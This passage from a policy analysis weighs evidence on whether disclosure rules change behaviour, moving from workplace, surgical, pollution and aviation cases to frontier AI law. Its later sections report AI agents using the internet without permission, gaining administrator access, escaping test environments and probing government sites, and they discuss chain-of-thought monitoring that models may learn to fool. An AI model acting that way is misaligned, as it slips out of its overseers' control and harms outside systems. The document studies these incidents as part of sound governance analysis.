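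Publicity doesn't always change behaviour. The US Department of Education has published lists of the colleges with the steepest price rises. Baker's *Name and Shame* compared colleges just above and just below the cutoff and found that being listed had no consistent effect on prices or enrolment.

### Publicity for workplace violations

In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers facing penalties of $40,000 or more. It didn't announce this policy. An employer facing a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one facing $39,000, so which of them appeared in a press release was partly a matter of chance.

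*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this to study other nearby employers in the same industry. After a press release, they committed fewer violations and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. According to Johnson's 2022 slides on the study, the effect reached employers up to 50 kilometres away.

Johnson found evidence that employers improved mainly to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The effect was much larger where unions were strong, and also larger where local newspapers were healthy. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) found that the press releases also led to more tips from whistleblowers, which in turn led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries.

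These results depend on an agency that inspects workplaces and fines employers. OSHA publicised violations that its own staff had found, so neither study shows what happens when companies write the disclosures themselves.

### Surgeons' report cards and the Toxics Release Inventory

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates from heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of danger that databases don't record, and so could improve a published score by refusing the riskiest patients.

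Early studies of the New York system found large improvements, but most covered only patients who had the operation. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) also studied elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals can't easily choose these patients because a heart attack is an emergency. The study compared New York and Pennsylvania with all other states from 1987 to 1994.

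In the two states with report cards, the patients who received bypass surgery were healthier than before. They had needed roughly 4 to 5 percent less hospital care in the year before surgery, relative to the trend elsewhere, while heart attack patients as a whole showed no such change. Surgeons operated more often, but all the extra operations went to less seriously ill patients. Among heart attack patients who had already been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. The evidence on deaths was mixed.

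One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. Even so, Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards made patients worse off overall, at least in the short run. A study limited to people who had surgery could have made the report cards look successful.

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, perhaps the best-known American disclosure programme, in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report every year how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and the late 1990s, but the figures are disputed.

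Some of this may have been a response to publicity. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. But the programme started everywhere at once, so economists have no good comparison group, and there are no comparable figures from before it. Congress also tightened the rules on toxic air pollution in 1990.

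It isn't certain how much pollution fell. Factories often estimate their releases, so changing the method of calculation can lower the reported figure even if actual releases stay the same. They also stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a set amount, even if they still release some. Lori Bennear calculated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this threshold might explain up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), De Marchi and Hamilton compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that pollution in the air hadn't always fallen as much as reported releases had.

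### When disclosure works

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, sets out the best-known theory of why some disclosure rules succeed. For a rule to work, people must get the information in a form and at a time that let them use it in decisions they already make, and they must be willing and able to act on it. The organisations that disclose must then notice how people respond and have a reason to improve.

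Restaurant grades fit this theory well, because a diner sees the letter at the door and can eat elsewhere, and the owner will notice the lost business. But Ho and colleagues point out that the book built its model case on the Los Angeles evidence, which makes the fit less impressive. Other studies do support parts of the theory. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp showed San Francisco's hygiene scores, interest in buying from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to the others. A prominent warning for the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9 percent. Moving mine records into financial reports similarly brought them to people already deciding whether to buy shares.

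The water studies suggest that the theory is incomplete, because utilities improved without much apparent pressure from the people who received the reports. The surgeons' case shows that disclosure can have bad results even when all three conditions hold. The surgeons noticed the response and had good reason to raise their scores, but refusing sick patients was easier than operating better.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

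Aviation has a reporting system that works mainly by helping people learn from incidents. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

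The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA took over the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can now report errors and hazards to NASA, which removes identifying details, sends alerts about urgent dangers and puts many of the accounts in a public database.

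The FAA generally won't fine or suspend someone who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or people with another recent violation. A pilot therefore has a selfish reason to report a mistake that nobody else may have noticed.

No study of this system is as strong as the one on OSHA's press releases. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and navigation have also improved. Reports are voluntary, so their number doesn't show how common a problem is. Alongside this confidential system, airlines must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that can compel evidence and publishes its findings.

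### What carries over to frontier AI

Restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles took off five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. Water suppliers have legal limits for more than 90 contaminants. But there is no agreed scale for the chance that a model will escape its developer's control, and SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests and thresholds, so customers can't compare two safety frameworks the way diners compare restaurant grades. A government could invent a simple grade anyway, but a poorly chosen measure would give companies a reason to improve the wrong thing.

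Customers also have less reason to respond. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant avoids food poisoning, but a business that gives up the most capable model to reduce the risk of a catastrophe bears the whole disadvantage and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Most of the possible victims aren't customers. The effect of restaurant grades on revenue is therefore a poor guide to how disclosure would affect catastrophic AI risk, though disclosure may do more about faults that hurt the buyer, such as security flaws. Investors may react to the cost of a lawsuit or a ban, as mine investors may have done, but they can't lose more than they invested, however many people a model harms.

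Frontier developers would at least notice a response, because there are few of them and the press covers each one closely. Bad publicity for one developer could easily influence its rivals, but Johnson's figure of 210 inspections doesn't apply to AI, because it is the sum of small improvements at many workplaces.

Johnson's finding about workers may apply better to AI companies, which compete hard for a small number of skilled researchers. These researchers can threaten to leave even without a union, though many also own a stake in the company and lose money if its value falls. Press releases about enforcement might also encourage more AI employees to report violations, as Heese and Leonelli found in other workplaces. But a state would first have to find violations and publicise them, and Cal OES has no inspectors like OSHA's.

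The most useful lesson for AI law may come from the water suppliers, because a company can learn from its own measurements even if readers don't understand its reports. A developer that has to describe how it contains a model during tests may discover that nobody is monitoring those tests. But water suppliers must test for particular contaminants on a schedule, while a developer that chooses its own tests can learn little by checking for only a few problems.

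Developers could also improve their published results without making their models safer. They could choose tests that a model is likely to pass, much as surgeons chose healthier patients. They could keep a worrying model for internal use, and most information about internal use goes to the state in confidence. Auditors who depend on developers for work might become as lenient as the inspectors who gave so many scores of 90. Independent air monitors helped researchers question the reported falls in pollution, but outsiders have no equivalent way to measure what happens on a developer's own network.

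Even if disclosure does make frontier AI safer, researchers may struggle to prove it. Los Angeles County has more than nine million people, yet by Jin and Leslie's count it had only 309 to 431 hospital admissions for foodborne illness a year. Ho and colleagues originally planned to use such admissions to judge a randomised trial of restaurant grades in the Seattle area, but found that the numbers varied too much by chance to reliably detect even a 20 percent fall. AI catastrophes are much rarer. Researchers also lack a good comparison group. SB 53 has a revenue threshold, rather like the size thresholds for water suppliers, but too few developers fall on either side of it.

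Researchers could instead count near misses, such as a model's unauthorised access to another company's systems. These are common enough to study, since OpenAI alone has reported more than 80 losses of control. But a developer that improves its monitoring will find more of them, so a rising count could reflect better safety. To interpret the numbers, researchers would also need to know how much testing each company did and how closely it monitored its models.

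Near misses are also where the aviation model fits best. A neutral body could collect accounts from developers and their staff, remove sensitive details and warn other companies about a weakness they might share. OpenAI staff who noticed agents using the internet without permission in May 2026 could have reported it there without first deciding whether the law required a report. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation because there are so few developers. Legislators would also have to decide how much legal protection to offer. Promising not to punish honest mistakes might bring in reports that a company would otherwise hide, but a developer that knowingly ran a dangerous test shouldn't be able to avoid penalties by reporting it afterwards.

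## Whether disclosure has changed what AI companies do

An increase in what companies publish after a disclosure rule takes effect is weak evidence that the rule works, because the new documents may describe what the companies were already doing. A change in how they build or test their models is stronger evidence. A fall in the harm those models do would be the strongest, but no study of AI disclosure seems to have measured that.

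Much of the research examines only what companies say in public. Stanford's transparency index and the study of White House commitments, for example, both score companies' public statements. An older audit of face-analysis software measured whether the products themselves changed.

### The Gender Shades audit

In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They tested the programs on 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and they named the companies that made them: Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++. All three programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

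That August, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies the first audit hadn't covered, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table shows how often each program got a person's gender wrong.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
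| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Raji and Buolamwini found that the three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The companies improved most for this group, which the audit had drawn attention to. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, still had error rates for these women in the range where the named companies had started, so the improvement probably wasn't just industry-wide progress.

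The comparison is good evidence that publicity changed an AI product, but it isn't conclusive. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may have improved too, from an even worse start. The named companies may also have been working on new versions already. Nor does the comparison show that the change reduced harm, and a more accurate program may attract more buyers who want to use it for surveillance.

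The auditors also had advantages that people who study catastrophic risk mostly lack. They could test the finished product without the company's help and express the fault as a number that engineers could improve and others could check. They also published their own findings rather than a company's self-report. The case is therefore stronger evidence for giving independent testers access than for requiring companies to write safety frameworks.

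### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City required a similar audit in Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Employers that use certain software to score or sort job candidates must get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary and tell candidates about the software. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If the software selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination.

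*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students looked for these documents from 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The study couldn't determine how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without an audit might be ignoring the law or might not use such software.

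Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. This may be because the software was mostly fair, but employers with low ratios also had a reason not to post their audits, since a rejected candidate could use a low ratio in a lawsuit.

New York City did little to check whether employers were complying with its law on hiring software. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years, which isn't surprising, because candidates can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

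New York's law on hiring audits led to few published audits, and there is no good evidence that it changed how employers hire. SB 53 leaves companies less room to decide whether it covers them, because it uses a computing threshold. But developers still judge for themselves whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, so a missing report is as hard to interpret as a missing audit in New York.

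### The first documents under the new AI laws

No study seems to have compared developers' safety practices before and after SB 53 took effect, or before and after they signed the EU's Code of Practice. Such a study would be hard to do because SB 53 applied to all the large developers on the same day, and outsiders can't see most of the practices that matter. Illinois's audits may help from 2028, but there will be no earlier audits to compare them with.

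The evidence so far consists of documents. Shen and colleagues compared the training data summaries that three developers posted under AB 2013. Anthropic's was the most detailed and partly explained how the company acquires and processes data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the summaries was specific enough to change how companies use data.

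SB 53 and the EU's rules clearly influenced OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, but it is unknown whether that document has changed how the company's engineers work.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI reported large changes in the second half of 2026. It paused some of its training twice and tightened the environments in which it trains and tests models. It is hard to tell whether the incidents or the publicity led to these changes, because the two came close together and there is no other company to compare with. The order of events gives some clues.

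| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What was public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff noticed agents using the internet without permission, but testing continued | Nothing about the warning signs |
| 20 July | Reported that it had paused internal use of a new model after failures | The breach at Hugging Face, but not OpenAI's part in it |
| July and August | Halted risky research runs and paused some training for two weeks | OpenAI's part in the breach |
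| 20 September | Stopped a training run after a model reached the internet | Several earlier incidents, but not this one |
| 25 September | Announced a wider pause, which ended on 1 October | Unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites, disclosed hours earlier |

After the breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The new monitoring required roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored. Because these changes delayed work and used substantial computing power, they are better evidence of a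 change in behaviour than a new policy document would be.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the breach and because of signs that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first pause to July. If that is right, Astra can't have prompted it, because OpenAI didn't decide that the model might be Critical until 7 August. But that decision led to stricter monitoring of Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI would have needed some of its new safeguards even if nobody had heard of the breach.

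The breach also gave OpenAI private reasons to act. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company, which any business would want to fix. On 20 July, a day before it publicly admitted its part in the breach, OpenAI described a pause in the internal use of a new model, so it could evidently stop work without a public scandal.

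Publicity may also have mattered, since OpenAI let testing continue after the warning signs in May, when the public did not know about them. But the July attack was much more serious, which could explain the different response.

The causes of the September pause are also hard to separate. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI first stopped the affected run and only later decided to pause its other work, but in November OpenAI dated the whole pause from 20 September. If the wider pause began within a day or so of the escape, the escape probably caused it. But publicity may have played a part if OpenAI waited until 25 September, when it was about to disclose the incidents on government websites.

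Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. Anthropic disclosed this publicly too, but when OpenAI paused, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Publicity alone evidently doesn't make a company pause. But the comparison is rough, because Anthropic's models, unlike OpenAI's, hadn't broken out of a closed environment.

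Most likely, the breach gave OpenAI enough reason to repair its systems, and publicity made it act faster and explain more. METR and Redwood Research probably wouldn't have investigated without the publicity.

### Did the reforms work?

By November, OpenAI's changes went well beyond the immediate repairs. It published *Managing frontier AI risk* on the 18th, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of its test environments. A model must pass a safety review before staff can use it outside research, and another before release. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff can also propose incidents for public disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements.

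OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue. Other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so its early documents may fall well short of what a nuclear regulator would accept.

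These accounts come from OpenAI, which had an obvious reason to present its safeguards favorably and published the November account two days after California sued it. Most of the reforms in that account predate the lawsuit, though. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reports that the state blames the breach on a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If the state is right, the new rules could weaken once public attention moves on. Johnson also reports METR's testimony to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. OpenAI's new monitoring also relies mainly on AI systems, at least for the first alerts.

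There is little evidence on whether the reforms reduced danger. OpenAI announced stronger network controls on 18 August, but about a month later a model reached the internet through a configuration error. This time monitors detected the escape and OpenAI stopped the run, apparently on the same day, whereas in the spring its agents had used the internet without permission for weeks. If OpenAI's account is accurate, that is an improvement, but one quick response doesn't show that the company will catch the next escape.

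### A training error that other companies could look for

Disclosure can also help companies learn from one another's mistakes. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. Research by Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in this reasoning.

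OpenAI has also reported that it accidentally graded the reasoning of some models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, while training them, according to a community post called *AI News*. This could have made the reasoning less reliable, because a model rewarded for its reasoning could learn to make it look safer than it really is. The affected samples were a fairly small part of each model's training, and OpenAI has built an automated system to detect the problem.

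Another developer can search its own training code for the same mistake with little effort. No developer seems to have said publicly that it did so because of OpenAI's report, so the benefit is unconfirmed. But the report is more useful to other engineers than a general promise to manage risk, and SB 53 wouldn't normally have required it.

### How disclosure can backfire

Penalising companies for what they admit may have a similar effect to grading a model on its written reasoning. California's lawsuit uses OpenAI's internal policies and its own count of its losses of control against it, which gives other developers a reason to monitor less and promise less.

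No evidence has emerged that a frontier developer has reduced its testing for this reason, although a company that did so would be unlikely to announce it. There is better evidence that promises have become vaguer. OpenAI replaced its commitment to particular misalignment safeguards with one to "appropriate" measures, though its reasons are disputed. Vague disclosures can also do harm. Shen and colleagues cite research on "transparency-washing", in which companies publish enough to make people believe that something important has changed when it hasn't.

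Minimum standards for tests and frameworks would limit both problems, but they would do less to reduce the danger that companies will take more risks once they know how close their rivals are.

### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) studies this danger with a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability score and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

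A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins without a disaster, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 1, and any capability score from 0 to 2 is equally likely. Team A scores 1.3 and team B scores 1.0. If each team knows only its own score, its best choice is a safety level of half that score. A chooses 0.65 and B chooses 0.5, so A wins by 0.65 to 0.5. The chance of disaster is 35 percent.

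Now suppose both scores are public. If A still chose 0.65, B could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.35, and it prefers a dangerous win to losing. A can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, because then B can't get ahead even with no safety. That cut doubles the chance of disaster to 70 percent.

Publishing the scores has the opposite effect when one team is far ahead. If B's score were only 0.2, A would see that B couldn't catch up and could choose full safety. Without that knowledge, A would still have chosen 0.65. The model gives these averages over all possible scores:

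| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither score | 1 | 0% |
| Its own score | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both scores | Its lead, up to a maximum of 1 | 42% |

The result depends on the assumptions. If scores range only from 0 to 1 and *e* is 0.5, publishing the scores lowers the average chance of disaster from 56 percent, when each team knows only its own score, to 42 percent, when it knows both.

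The model also assumes that the winner takes everything, that safety always costs speed, and that teams can't make agreements or check each other's precautions. Real developers can do well in second place. Poor safety can also slow a company down, as OpenAI found when it had to stop training. And the model covers only the sharing of information about capability, but a company that learns its rivals have strong safeguards may feel less pressure to weaken its own.

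The public documents that SB 53 requires probably do little to intensify a race between AI companies, because the companies already advertise what their released models can do. Details of how far an unreleased model has surpassed public ones are more likely to alarm a rival, which is a good reason to give them to a regulator in confidence.

OpenAI wants companies to share some information about their progress as part of an agreement to limit the race between them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by developers, backed by governments, so that safety keeps pace with capability. In a later proposal, the company argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It suggested requiring developers to show that their safeguards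 are adequate before they pass agreed capability thresholds. To help create a common measure of progress, OpenAI also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time.

Shared thresholds would change the race model's assumptions, because each team would know that its rivals had to meet the same safety requirements. But OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the thresholds would be or what a developer would have to show to pass one. Until companies agree on both, they could learn from the published measure how close the race is without gaining any reason to slow down.
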